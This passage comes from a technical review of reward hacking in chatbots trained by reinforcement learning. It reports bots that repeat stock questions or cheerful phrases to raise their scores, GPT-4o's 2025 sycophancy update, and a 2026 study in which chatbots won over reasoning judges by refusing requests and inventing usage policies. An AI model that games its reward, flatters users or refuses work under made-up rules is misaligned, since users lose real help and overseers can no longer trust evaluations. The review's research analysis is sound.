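In 2020, the bot rewarded for its own positive words had the lowest total rating of the eight single-reward bots but drew the most positive reactions from users. Only a bot trained on the mixed reward drew better reactions (0.25), and its total rating was even lower, at 11.30. Across the eight single-reward bots, the correlation between users' reactions and the total rating was −0.23, so warm reactions poorly predicted how people would rate the conversation.

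This bot's diversity rating was 2.17 points lower than the original chatbot's, which accounted for more than half of its total loss in ratings. Relatedness to what the user had said fell from 2.43 to 1.88. Empathy was the only rating that didn't fall. People apparently found the bot as caring as the original, but more repetitive and less responsive to what they said.

The 2019 laughter bot had a similar pattern of scores. It came second of eight for empathy and last for both diversity and relatedness. The 2020 laughter bot did better, coming fifth of eight overall. That version learned from a log three times as large, recognised more kinds of laughter and started from a different chatbot, so it is unclear why it did better.

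Rewarding the user's positive words worked better than rewarding the bot's. In 2019 the bot trained this way had the highest total of the eight. In 2020 it came first for quality but fourth in total. The 2.35-point gap between its 2020 total and that of the bot rewarded for its own positive words could be due to chance. The 1.02-point gap in diversity is less likely to be, with 95% confidence intervals of about half a point either way. The 2019 study had no bot rewarded for its own sentiment, so the comparison comes from the 2020 study alone.

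All the bots in the table had lower totals than the chatbots they started from. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues had already reported that their training improved users' reactions but not the quality ratings. They thought this was because the rewards didn't fully cover what makes a good conversation.

The researchers rewarded the bot's own positive words because, in their log, replies that users voted up were more positive than replies they voted down. But the bot trained on this score received slightly below-average votes (−0.04), while the original chatbot's were well above average (0.27).

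The likely explanation is that most bots in the log had learned only to predict text, so they mostly said cheerful things where people would, for example in reply to good news. Users may have voted for a cheerful reply because it suited the conversation. The reward did not depend on context, so training could make the bot cheerful everywhere.

### "i'm so excited for you!"

Saleh and colleagues also rewarded bots for their own positive words, but they scored the words with DeepMoji and trained the bots through self-play instead of on logged conversations. In a sample conversation, their VHRL bot, which was trained on whole replies as well as words, answers "hello!" with "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a great time!" The user asks how it is. The bot says that things are a lot of fun and that it's great the user has so many hobbies, although the user hasn't mentioned any. The user then talks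 about reading and cycling around Boston, and the bot replies "i'm so excited for you!" When the user thanks it, the bot says "you're a good person".

The sunroom probably didn't come from the sentiment reward. The bot the team trained to avoid toxic language also mentions a sunroom when a user calls it an idiot: "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me." Both bots started from the same chatbot and seem to have kept the first half of the sentence. Only the bot rewarded for sentiment finished it with "a great time!", which suggests training added enthusiasm to phrases the chatbot already used.

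| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relevance to the user | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning (second study) | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 |
| Sentiment reward, REINFORCE | 2.80 | 4.55 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 13.68 |
| Sentiment reward, VHRL | 2.72 | 4.30 | 4.32 | 2.50 | 13.84 |

The printed totals are 12.43 and 12.28, but as in Case 4, they don't match the sums of the ratings. Going by those sums, both bots did only slightly worse than the original. The REINFORCE bot lost about half a point in diversity, far less than the 2.17 points lost by the 2020 bot with nearly the same reward.

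Self-play may account for this, since it gave the bot the true score for every cheerful sentence it tried. The test conversations were also allowed to be as short as three turns, instead of six. A user may find "i'm so excited for you!" charming the first time but will recognize it as a stock phrase by the third.

Unlike the question reward, the sentiment reward was equally easy to learn with both methods. Saleh and colleagues attribute this to sentiment depending mostly on word choice, which word-level REINFORCE can adjust directly.

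### Gaming, or doing as asked?

If the 2020 bot rewarded for its own sentiment was meant to converse well, it meets the three conditions for specification gaming set out at the start. Its language scored as more positive than the original chatbot's, people thought its conversation was worse, and the comparison with the original shows that this decline came with the training.

But the designers did get the positive language they asked for. Jaques and colleagues present the result as a success because it shows that a reward can control a bot's tone better than their earlier technique of adding sentiment to ordinary training. They argue that many practical applications need language that is "appropriate, positive, and polite", even if some users then think less of the conversation. Saleh and colleagues similarly observe that a REINFORCE bot trained on a mixture of rewards used more positive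 and less toxic language than the original chatbot, though its overall conversation quality was slightly lower.

This is a fair defence of the cheerful tone, since a company may well prefer a helpline chatbot that is a little bland to one that is occasionally rude. It is a weaker defence of the monotony, because no application needs a bot that says the same pleasant thing to everyone, and a helpline bot has to respond to what the caller said. The cheerfulness is therefore better described as requested behaviour, while the loss of variety and relevance is closer to gaming, because the formula rewarded positive replies even when they ignored what the user said.

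The evidence of gaming is weaker for the bots rewarded for users' reactions. These bots were not directly rewarded for cheerfulness but learned it as a strategy, and being kind to people is a reasonable way to make them feel better. Their cheerfulness counts as gaming only if users reacted positively just to be polite. The low correlation between reactions and ratings suggests that they did, but the researchers did not ask users why they responded as they did.

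### Predicting how the user will feel

Other researchers tried to reward chatbots for how users felt without collecting new conversations for every training run. They trained one network to predict or simulate the user's next message and another to converse.

*HappyBot* (Shin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) trained a classifier to label the sentiment of messages with about 91% accuracy. It used those labels to train a second model to predict the sentiment of the user's next message from a message and a reply, but this model was right only about 71% of the time. Its prediction was the reward for a seq2seq chatbot, which also continued with ordinary prediction training to keep its replies readable.

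The team trained a second bot the same way but rewarded it for the sentiment of its own reply. Crowdworkers then rated replies to 50 dialogues on five-point scales, with three workers rating each reply.

| What produced the reply | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2seq chatbot without a reward | 3.013 | 3.173 | 2.967 |
| Reward for the reply's own sentiment | 3.180 | 3.187 | 3.140 |
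| Reward for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.327 | 3.593 | 3.327 |
| A person | 3.651 | 3.752 | 3.718 |

In one dialogue, the speaker says they froze when it was their turn to get on a roller coaster. The bot that was rewarded for the sentiment of its own replies said "That sounds like a lot of fun!", while the bot rewarded for predicted sentiment said "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." The chatbot without a reward made the same mistake as the first bot, saying "That sounds so fun!" and asking what kind of coaster it was, so the reward for positive words failed to correct the mistake but didn't cause it.

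The ratings are consistent with that reading. Rewarding the bot's own sentiment left relevance almost unchanged, without the loss of relatedness seen in the 2020 MIT study. But Shin and colleagues did not measure variety, and workers who read one reply per dialogue had little chance to notice that a bot kept using the same phrases.

### Choosing joy

The reward in Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CheerBots*, was for an improvement in the speaker's mood. A simulated speaker, trained on a collection of conversations about emotional experiences, reacted to the chatbot's reply. The program then compared the reaction with the speaker's first message:

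reward = pleasantness of the last reaction − pleasantness of the first message

On the team's scale, "afraid" has a pleasantness of −0.12 and "joyful" 0.85. A conversation in which the speaker goes from afraid to joyful therefore earns a reward of 0.97, while one in which the speaker is joyful throughout earns 0. Training conversations lasted three turns.

Reinforcement learning changed only the part of the bot that picks the emotion of the next reply. A second part, which stayed fixed, then found or wrote a reply with that emotion. This kept the bot from learning to write gibberish, but it could still learn to choose the same emotions every time. Before training, its choices were spread fairly evenly over the available emotions. Afterwards, it favoured a few, such as joyful, proud and caring.

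The rewards made the version that picked its replies from existing ones less like real listeners. Its accuracy at finding the listener's actual reply among 100 candidates fell from 65.08% to 24.75%. Jhan and colleagues explain that the bot now preferred emotions that earned reward over the emotion that fitted the conversation. If the real listener had replied with a different emotion from the one the bot chose, the bot had already excluded the correct reply.

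People still rated the replies higher on five-point scales, with empathy rising from 3.33 to 3.65, coherence from 3.67 to 3.90 and fluency from 3.74 to 3.97. All three scores were higher than those for the real listeners' replies (3.51, 3.81 and 3.88). So the narrower choice of emotions did not make individual replies seem less relevant.

The survey may have favoured the cheerful bot because participants saw the speaker's reaction as well as the bot's reply. In the printed example about a job interview, the speaker answers the trained bot with "Thanks for the encouragement", but answers most of the other bots with doubts about the interview. These reactions probably influenced participants' judgements of which reply showed more empathy. Fluency ratings also rose, even though both versions chose from replies that people had written. This suggests that participants' overall liking influenced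 all three ratings.

A longer sample conversation shows a limit of the approach. The speaker has failed a computer science exam, and the bot replies that the subject isn't easy, then adds that it had wanted to keep its own A but got a B. Each remark might be a suitable reply to someone, but the second offers little comfort to a person who has just failed.

### Making people anxious

The target emotion in this method need not be pleasant. In *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*, an overlapping team (Su, Jhan and colleagues, 2021) trained chatbots to steer a simulated partner towards any of eight emotions, including joy, hope, anger and anxiety. The reward measured how close the partner's answer came to the target emotion. A second score, for coherence, was higher when a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the bot's reply given the message.

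Without the coherence score, the bots gave almost the same reply every time, and the replies had little to do with the message. The overlap between a bot's replies was near 0.99, where 1 means they are identical. With the score, the overlap in the anxiety runs was between 0.71 and 0.80, so the replies varied more, but still less than those of the untrained chatbot, which had an overlap of 0.62.

Anxiety was the only emotion the team tested on people, with 19 participants. This table shows the distance between the participants' answers and the target emotion, so a lower number means more anxious.

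| Simulated partner used in training | Distance from anxiety | Relevance of the bot's reply (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained chatbot) | 0.41 | 3.10 |
| DialoGPT | 0.27 | 3.89 |
| Chatbot trained on film dialogue | 0.47 | 4.21 |
| Chatbot that picks existing replies | 0.46 | 3.68 |
| All three | 0.39 | 3.21 |

Su and colleagues conclude that their method can significantly induce people to express anxiety, but the table supports this for only one of the four trained bots. Two others drew answers further from anxiety than the untrained chatbot did, and the fourth made hardly any difference. All four had succeeded with simulated partners, so success in simulation did not reliably carry over to people.

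Relevance rose in all four cases, but it fell when the same team rewarded bots for getting people to mention food. Those bots usually ended up asking "What is your favorite food?" regardless of the context, and their relevance dropped as low as 1.47. The difference may be because a stock question reliably gets people to name a food, whereas making them anxious takes a remark about their own situation.

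Su and colleagues warned that someone could use their framework to train bots that manipulate people into feeling anxious, sad or angry. They proposed labelling replies written with that intention and building a classifier to detect them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A much larger system later showed a related problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. On 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

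This resembles the hand-written rewards for cheerfulness because users' immediate approval became part of the reward, and a model can win approval by being agreeable. But the reward was not a hand-written formula, and OpenAI did not attribute the problem to the votes alone. Jaques and colleagues had found such votes too rare to train on, which is not a problem for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The small-scale tests before release were also misleading. Users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

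## Remedies: harder rewards, mixed rewards and staying close to ordinary language

After the repeated question in Case 4, Saleh and colleagues looked for rewards that a bot could not satisfy with one stock sentence, and combined several rewards into one score. Jaques and colleagues kept the simple rewards but penalised the bot for drifting from ordinary language. Other teams replaced the formula with a person or a trained network that judged the replies. The penalty for drifting has the clearest evidence, but it recovered at most about half of the drop in ratings that reinforcement learning had caused.

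### A penalty for toxic language

The toxicity reward is a penalty equal to a classifier's estimate of the probability that the bot's reply is toxic. Saleh and colleagues trained the classifier on 160,000 online comments labelled for toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity hate. They presented this reward as harder to exploit than the question score.

The researchers had the bots reply to 10,000 test messages and counted the replies containing a swear word. The original chatbot swore in 1.5% of its replies. After training on the penalty, the share fell to less than a third of that. The count did not rely on the classifier, so the bots had not merely learned to fool it.

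The change did not lower people's ratings much. Summed over the four ratings, the REINFORCE bot trained on this penalty scored 13.44 and the VHRL bot 14.32, compared with 14.27 for the original.

The penalty is easy to avoid, however, because "I don't know" and almost any other stock phrase are inoffensive. The bots probably didn't learn to rely on such replies because the reward for them was so small. Suppose the classifier gave 1 to the 1.5% of replies with a swear word and 0 to all others. After the team's standardisation, a toxic reply would earn −8.1 and every other reply 0.12. Training would strongly discourage the few toxic replies but barely favour one inoffensive reply over another.

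In one sample conversation, a user calls the VHRL bot an idiot, and it replies with the irrelevant remark about a sunroom quoted in Case 5. When the user calls that stupid, the bot says "i'm sorry you had to go through that." In another sample, the bot answers "you're so stupid" with "you're cute". The classifier checks only the bot's reply, so these replies would pass even though they don't deal with the insult. But the original chatbot changed the subject just as abruptly. When a user wished it luck with its job search, it asked about the most dangerous thing the user had ever done. The VHRL bot was rated slightly more relevant than the original (2.64 against 2.47), so the penalty probably did not cause the irrelevance.

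### Similarity to the user's message

Both groups also rewarded replies that resembled the user's message, to keep the bot on topic. In most versions, a separate network turned the message and the reply into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the reward was higher when the two lists were closer. In 2020 Jaques and colleagues also tried a simpler score based on shared words.

| Study and method | What the reward compared | Relevance before and after | Total before and after |
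|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019, KL-control | Meaning | 3.02 → 2.11 | 18.59 → 12.43 |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2020, KL-control | Meaning | 2.43 → 2.03 | 16.03 → 12.85 |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2020, KL-control | Shared words | 2.43 → 2.45 | 16.03 → 14.60 |
| Saleh and colleagues, REINFORCE | Meaning | 2.47 → 2.73 | 14.27 → 13.50 |
| Saleh and colleagues, VHRL | Meaning | 2.47 → 2.22 | 14.27 → 12.32 |

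The totals are sums of five ratings in the first three rows and four in the last two, so they are comparable only within a row. The total of 12.43 was the lowest of the eight single-reward bots in 2019, and 12.85 was the second lowest in 2020.

The similarity reward was meant to make replies more relevant, but in three of the five runs people found them less relevant. Saleh and colleagues' VHRL bot learned to score higher on similarity than their REINFORCE bot, but people rated its replies half a point lower for relevance. Their Transformer, which was trained without reinforcement learning, also scored well on similarity, but its relevance rating was no better than the original chatbot's.

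A good answer often does not resemble the question. If a user asks "Where do you live?", the reply "Near the harbour" is relevant but not very similar to the question, while repeating the question would give the highest possible similarity. The DialoGPT bot in Case 1 copied messages outright, but the bots in these studies are not known to have done so. In the printed VHRL sample, the bot stays close to the topic but says little about it. It replies "sure" when asked whether it has any hobbies, and "do you play?" when asked for its favourite video game.

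The shared-words score did better, perhaps because it is harder for a bot to raise without mentioning something the user mentioned. But with 40 ratings per bot, the difference in relevance between the two 2020 bots is within the margin of error.

### Five rewards in one score

Saleh and colleagues argued that a combination of rewards with "sometimes conflicting objectives" would be difficult to exploit. Their mixture was

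reward = 0.15 × sentiment + 0.25 × question + 0.5 × repetition + 0.05 × similarity + 0.05 × toxicity

Each score was standardised first, and less repetition or toxicity gives a higher score. A bot is meant to gain from asking a question but lose more if it repeats one. This table uses invented standardised scores for a bot that has already asked "What music do you like?" and "What do you do?"

| The bot's next reply | Question score | Repetition score | Combined share of the reward |
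|---|---|---|---|
| "What music do you like?" | +1 | −1.5 | −0.50 |
| "I went sailing on Sunday." | −1 | +0.5 | 0.00 |
| "Where did you learn to sail?" | +1 | +0.5 | +0.50 |
| "What do you do?" | +1 | +0.5 | +0.50 |

The mixture removes the exploit from Case 4, because the repeated question about music now earns less than a statement. But this repetition score has the same loophole as the one in Case 2. It ignores stop words and question words, so a bot that asks "What do you do?" every turn could earn as much as one that asks a new question each time. The team did not report a bot exploiting this loophole.

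In their second rating study, people chatted with bots that different methods had trained on the mixture.

| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline learning with KL-control | 2.17 | 3.89 | 3.13 | 1.98 | 11.17 |
| VHRL with its two levels trained separately | 2.46 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 2.02 | 12.24 |
| REINFORCE | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 | 13.84 |
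| Before reinforcement learning | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 |
| VHRL | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 | 14.49 |

With the mixed reward, the bot trained with REINFORCE seems to have stopped repeating a single question. Its diversity rating was 3.67, compared with 2.45 when the question score was the whole reward. The original chatbot was still more varied, and its lead in diversity was larger than its lead in total score.

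Only VHRL scored higher than the original, by 0.22 points. The paper gives no margins of error, but in the MIT studies the 95% confidence intervals for most totals were plus or minus 1.5 to 2 points, so this lead is weak evidence that the bot had improved. It does suggest that a bot can learn this mixture without getting noticeably worse, which few of the bots in Cases 3 to 5 managed.

### A mixture did not stop Batch Q

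Batch Q is a counterexample to the claim that mixed rewards are hard to exploit. In 2019 the question score had less than a sixth of the weight in its mixture, but the bot still asked a question in every turn of the printed conversation.

A mixed reward protects against an exploit only if another score in the mixture penalises it. In the 2019 mixture, no other score fell directly when the bot asked a question, and none penalised repetition. The 2020 mixture did penalise repetition, but Batch Q still received the lowest diversity rating of any bot in that study.

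The counterexample has a weakness, because the faults of offline learning described in Case 3 may prevent a bot from responding to a penalty that would otherwise have worked. There is also no sign that Batch Q exploited the mixture of rewards as a whole. Saleh and colleagues' claim may therefore hold for a total score even when a bot exploits one part of it.

The KL-control bots allow a fairer test of mixed rewards, because Jaques and colleagues used the same method to train one bot on the mixture and eight others on a single reward each.

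| Reward | Total in 2019 | Total in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| Best single reward | 15.40 | 15.48 |
| Average of the eight single rewards | 13.67 | 14.03 |
| Worst single reward | 12.43 | 12.05 |

The mixture came third of nine in 2019 but last in 2020, behind every bot trained on a single reward. One reason may be that the 2020 mixture gave a quarter of its weight to the two rewards that did worst on their own, sentence similarity and positive words in the bot's own replies.

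Choosing the weights is itself a problem. In 2020 the team tried only three sets of weights and judged them by chatting with the resulting bots. This is a sensible way to catch an obvious failure, but the final safeguard was then the developers' own judgement of the conversation, which the formula was supposed to express.

### A penalty for leaving ordinary language

KL-control does not change the reward formula's idea of a good reply. It subtracts a penalty that grows as the chatbot's policy moves away from the language prior (the original chatbot). Jaques and colleagues wrote the objective as

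E[r] / c − KL(policy, prior)

E[r] is the average reward. The number c sets how much the reward counts, and a larger c makes it count less. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(policy, prior) = average of log (policy's probability of the reply / prior's probability of the reply)

The average is over the replies that the policy produces. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. A bot that keeps producing replies that are very unlikely under the prior receives a large penalty.

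A short calculation gives the policy that maximises this objective. Write q for the policy's probability of a reply and p for the prior's. The objective is then the average, under the policy, of

r/c + log p − log q

The first two terms are the logarithm of p × exp(r/c). Adding up p × exp(r/c) over all replies gives a total Z, and dividing by Z turns these products into a new set of probabilities, q*. The objective can now be written as

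log Z − KL(q, q*)

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when q equals q*:

best probability = prior probability × exp(r/c) / Z

Suppose 20% of the prior's replies are questions, and a question earns a reward of 1 while any other reply earns 0. With c = 2, questions have a weight of 0.2 × exp(0.5) = 0.33, and other replies keep a weight of 0.8. The best share of questions is then 0.33 / 1.13, or 29%.

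| c | exp(1/c) | Best share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 97% |
| No penalty | – | 100% |

A strong enough penalty leads the bot to ask somewhat more questions, rather than one every time. At c = 0.2, the penalty hardly restrains the bot. Both MIT studies used c = 2 and do not report trying other values. The papers also describe c as the weight placed on the reward, although their formula divides the reward by c. If the program multiplied the reward by 2 instead, the best share of questions in this example would be 65%.

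### What the penalty should preserve

Two replies that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities, because the formula multiplies both by the same number. This is directly relevant to the failures in Cases 3 and 4.

In the invented example in Case 4, one round of REINFORCE raised "What music do you like?" from 50% to 85% and lowered "Where did you learn to sail?" from 10% to 8%. The best policy under KL-control with c = 2 would raise both, to 59% and 12%, and the first would still be five times as likely as the second.

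The policy stays grammatical for the same reason. If "where did you go?" is 10,000 times as likely as "where did you say to me?" under the prior, the best policy keeps that ratio, because both get the same question score.

The penalty can also outweigh an inflated estimate. In Case 3, the offline bot estimated the value of "say" at 0.90 and "go" at 0.51, so it chose "say". Suppose the prior gives "go" a probability of 40% and "say" 0.01%. Halving each value, because c = 2, and adding the logarithm of the prior probability gives −0.66 for "go" and −8.76 for "say". The estimate for "say" would have to rise to about 17 before the bot would choose it.

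In practice the protection is weaker than this calculation suggests. The bot has to learn the combined value, including the penalty, from the same limited log, so its estimate for a word missing from the log can still be wrong. Jaques and colleagues tried one version that used the highest estimate for the next word, as ordinary Q-learning does, and another, Ψ-learning, that used a soft maximum over all the estimates. They expected the soft maximum to reduce overestimation.

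The formula also limits what the bot can learn. If the prior would give an excellent reply one time in a million, a reward of 1 at c = 2 raises this to less than two in a million. A dull chatbot therefore stays fairly dull under a strong penalty, because the penalty preserves its faults as well as its grammar.

### Better than Batch Q, worse than no reinforcement learning

| Bot | Total in 2019 | Total in 2020 |
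|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Batch Q, without KL-control | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| KL-control with ordinary Q-learning | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| Ψ-learning with a prior averaged over several chatbots | 14.44 | not tested |

All the KL-control bots did better than Batch Q. In both years, the KL-control bots as a group differed statistically significantly from the methods without KL-control as a group. Each version of KL-control came first once, so the soft maximum made no consistent difference. The averaged prior, which combined the word probabilities of several chatbots, received the best quality rating in 2019 (2.60) but not the best total.

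In 2020, reinforcement learning without the penalty lowered scores by 7.33 points. KL-control recovered 3.48 or 2.60 of those points (47% or 35%), depending on the version. In 2019 it recovered a similar share, between 31% and 49%, depending on the version and on which reading of Batch Q's misprinted row is right.

In 2019, the penalty based on ordinary language raised fluency from 2.36 for Batch Q to 3.24 and 3.73. In 2020, its main benefit was that the bot repeated itself less, although one would expect such a penalty to help most with fluency. The better KL-control bot led Batch Q by 1.50 points on diversity, 0.93 on quality and 0.92 on relatedness, but only 0.03 on fluency.

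Even so, its diversity rating was 1.40 points below the original chatbot's. A mild tilt towards rewarded replies, like the change from 20% to 29% in the example, could hardly cause a drop that large. If the rewards were on a similar scale to the example's, the trained bots must have been quite different from the best policy the formula describes. This would fit Case 2's explanation that the log was too small.

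The question reward gives the strongest evidence for KL-control. In 2019, a bot trained only on this reward, with the KL penalty, had a total score of 14.71, the second highest of the eight single-reward bots. The team noted that it was "easily able to exploit this reward" with new users, so it still scored well on questions despite the penalty, which apparently kept it from ruining the rest of the conversation to do so. In 2020, the corresponding bot scored 14.05 and had the highest relatedness rating of the eight.

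But the original chatbots, trained without any reward, did better still. The offline KL-control bot also came last in the comparison by Saleh and colleagues, behind bots that learned through self-play and, as far as the paper describes, had no KL penalty. KL-control works well as a fix for offline learning, but these results don't show that offline learning is a good way to train a chatbot.

### Letting a person pick the reply

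Both kinds of remedy described so far still rely on a reward formula written by the designers. *Deep Active Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Asghar, Poupart and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with a person's choices. After each message, the program displayed five candidate replies, and the user typed the number of the best one or wrote a better reply. The network then learned to predict that reply by ordinary maximum-likelihood training. It had no formula to exploit because it never received a score.

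One trainer taught the bot with 200 messages he chose. Five other people then judged its replies to 100 new messages as good or bad on four criteria.

| Training | Coherent | Relevant | Interesting | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 79% | 37% | 14% | 8% |
| Film dialogue and chat logs | 81% | 44% | 21% | 15% |
| The same, plus 200 choices by the trainer | 88% | 63% | 42% | 29% |

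The gains are large for so little training, but the test was easy. All 100 test messages reworded messages from the training, such as "How are you doing?" for "How's it going?", so the bot mainly had to match each one to a familiar message and reproduce what the trainer had liked. Questions also had an advantage in the last column, since the judges counted a reply as engaging if it encouraged the user to continue, for example by asking something.

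Asghar and colleagues also had a trainer teach one copy of the bot to be cheerful, using 100 exchanges. When asked for comfort, it replied "There there, feel better." This cheerfulness suits the message better than the "i'm so excited for you!" in Case 5, presumably because the trainer chose each reply to fit the message. But the method is laborious, since a person has to read five replies at every turn, and the bot learns that person's taste. Making it learn faster did not help, because at high learning rates it forgot what it already knew.

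Voting took users less effort but gave the MIT team less to learn from. The bot that Jaques and colleagues trained on users' votes came third of eight in 2020, with a total of 14.53, and sixth in 2019, with 13.00. In 2020 it did not receive more favourable votes than the other bots, even though votes were its only reward.

### A judge that learns along with the bot

In 2017, Li and colleagues replaced their 2016 formula with a second network, trained to estimate the probability that a person, not the bot, had written the last reply in a conversation. That probability was the bot's reward. In each round of training, they updated the second network five times, using human replies as positive examples and the bot's latest replies as negative ones, and then updated the bot once.

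If the bot starts to answer everything with "What do you do?", the question appears repeatedly among the negative examples, and the judge can learn to recognise it. The exploit should therefore stop earning rewards after a while, whereas a fixed formula such as the question score would reward it forever.

The arrangement also caused a new failure. When the bot was trained only on the judge's score, its language broke down after a few hours, even though it had started as a trained seq2seq model. Li and colleagues explained that once the bot happened to get worse, the judge could identify nearly all its replies as machine-written. The bot then got low scores for nearly everything and rarely produced a good reply by chance, so it had few good examples to learn from.

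Their solution was to also train the bot on human replies, giving each one a reward of 1. This amounts to alternating between reinforcement learning and ordinary maximum-likelihood training. Like KL-control, it pulls the bot back towards ordinary language, but it uses human replies as the reference instead of an earlier version of the bot.

The judge's score was also too coarse, because it covered the whole reply. If the bot answered "what's your name" with "I don't know", all three words became less likely, although "I" is a fine way to start an answer. The team therefore scored partial replies too. One method completed each partial reply five times and averaged the judge's scores, so a 20-word reply needed 100 completions.

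The team reported that the bot's replies were more interesting and less repetitive than those of standard seq2seq models. This improvement cannot be attributed to the learned judge alone, because the team also used several hand-written rules. They removed very short replies from the training data, made the bot learn less from replies full of common words, and penalised words the bot had already used.

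A fixed judge is easier to train with, but it brings back the risk of exploitation. *Towards Robust Online Dialogue Response Generation* (Cui, Meng and colleagues, 2022) rewarded a chatbot when a classifier found its reply consistent with the conversation, and added a KL penalty modelled partly on the MIT work. The bot's consistency score improved, but the same classifier produced that score, so the result could not show whether the bot had learned to exploit it. The study's human raters compared other versions of the chatbot.

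Cui and colleagues also left the bot's weights unchanged and used the classifier to choose among 20 candidate replies. When the bot talked to itself, the share of replies that the classifier accepted at the tenth turn rose from 21.9% to 86.4%. This method can still select replies that the classifier wrongly accepts, but all the candidates come from the unmodified chatbot.

### KL penalties in current training

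The combination of a learned judge and a KL penalty later became common in training large language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a chatbot trains on its score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a typical part of this method, because the chatbot may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. It gives the objective as

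E[r] − β × KL(policy, prior)

This is the MIT objective multiplied by c, with β in place of c. The bot usually receives the reward at the end of the reply, but the penalty applies to each word, so a strange word incurs a penalty as soon as the bot writes it.

The penalty also preserves some of the bad replies that the prior already gives. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that this forces a trade-off between the average return, which includes the penalty, and the probability of bad outputs. For example, if a chatbot swears in 1.5% of its replies and each such reply earns −1, the formula for the best policy gives a swearing rate of 0.9% at c = 2. At c = 0.2 the rate falls to 0.01%, but then the penalty does little to stop the bot from exploiting the rest of its reward.

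The penalty also doesn't distinguish between good and bad uses of ordinary language. A bot that always gives a reply with a prior probability of 2% incurs a penalty of log 50, or 3.9. If the reply's prior probability is one in a trillion, the penalty is 27.6. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing gibberish than stock phrases, which may be why the KL-control bots in Case 5 drifted into cheerful commonplaces while Batch Q drifted into nonsense.

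Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left out the KL penalty by default because it had not improved performance in their trials. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they used a large language model as the standard of quality, trained smaller models to imitate its scores, and then trained chatbots to score well with these smaller judges. When the judges gave a score straight away, the chatbots' scores from them kept rising during training, while their scores from the large model began to fall.

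Judges that reasoned before giving a score only appeared to solve the problem. Chatbots trained with them also scored well with the large model, but when Liu and colleagues read the replies, they found that the chatbot was using a trick. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and declared its refusal appropriate. The trick also worked on a judge from another family of tests, where a fairly small chatbot won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with a much stronger model.

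Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, went back to written rules, but added them during training. A language model regularly checks the chatbot's replies for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for each. A judge then applies the penalties to every reply. In tests on counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue longer and gave better results, including in multi-turn conversations.

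Such a system might have detected the 2019 bots' repeated question during training and penalised it before anyone chatted with the finished bots. It would still have depended on the language model identifying the habit as bad, and the refusals that impressed Liu and colleagues' judges suggest that this is not guaranteed.

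## What the cases share, where they differ and what they show about language

In most of the cases, the score depended on a single turn, and the bot could raise it without the user's help. The outcomes still varied widely. People preferred one bot to its predecessor but rated another close to the bottom of the scale.

| Case | What the score measured | Who controls it | Turns it covers | Training method | What the bot did | Did human ratings fall? |
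|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ease of answering | How unlikely a dull answer is, as estimated by a fixed model | Bot | 1 | REINFORCE in self-play | Often ended its turn with a question, sometimes an evasive one | No, people preferred it |
| 2. Repetition | Difference from the speaker's previous turn | Bot | 2 | Same bot as Case 1 | Looped through three utterances | No separate rating |
| 3. Questions, from a log | Question word and question mark, as part of a mixture | Bot | 1 | Offline Q-learning | Asked a question every turn in broken English | Yes |
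| 4. Questions, in self-play | Question word together with question mark | Bot | 1 | REINFORCE in self-play | Repeated one question | Yes |
| 5. Cheerfulness of the bot | Happy emojis predicted for the bot's reply | Bot | 1 | Offline with KL-control, or self-play | Gushed whatever the user said | Yes offline, slightly in self-play |
| 5. Cheerfulness of the user | Happy emojis or laughter in the user's answer | Both (the bot prompts it, the user writes it) | 1 | Offline with KL-control | Became supportive and cheerful | Yes, but clearly only in 2019 |

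In 2019 Jaques and colleagues called the question score "easily exploitable by the agent itself", unlike the scores that depended on a person's reaction. The table only partly supports this distinction. The two bots that did worst both had a question score they could raise on their own, but people also rated bots trained on users' reactions lower than the chatbots those bots were built from.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

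Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, a common name for specification gaming in reinforcement learning. Their definition compares a true reward, which expresses what the designers want, with the proxy used in training. J stands for the total reward a policy earns on average, with later rewards discounted. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

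J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

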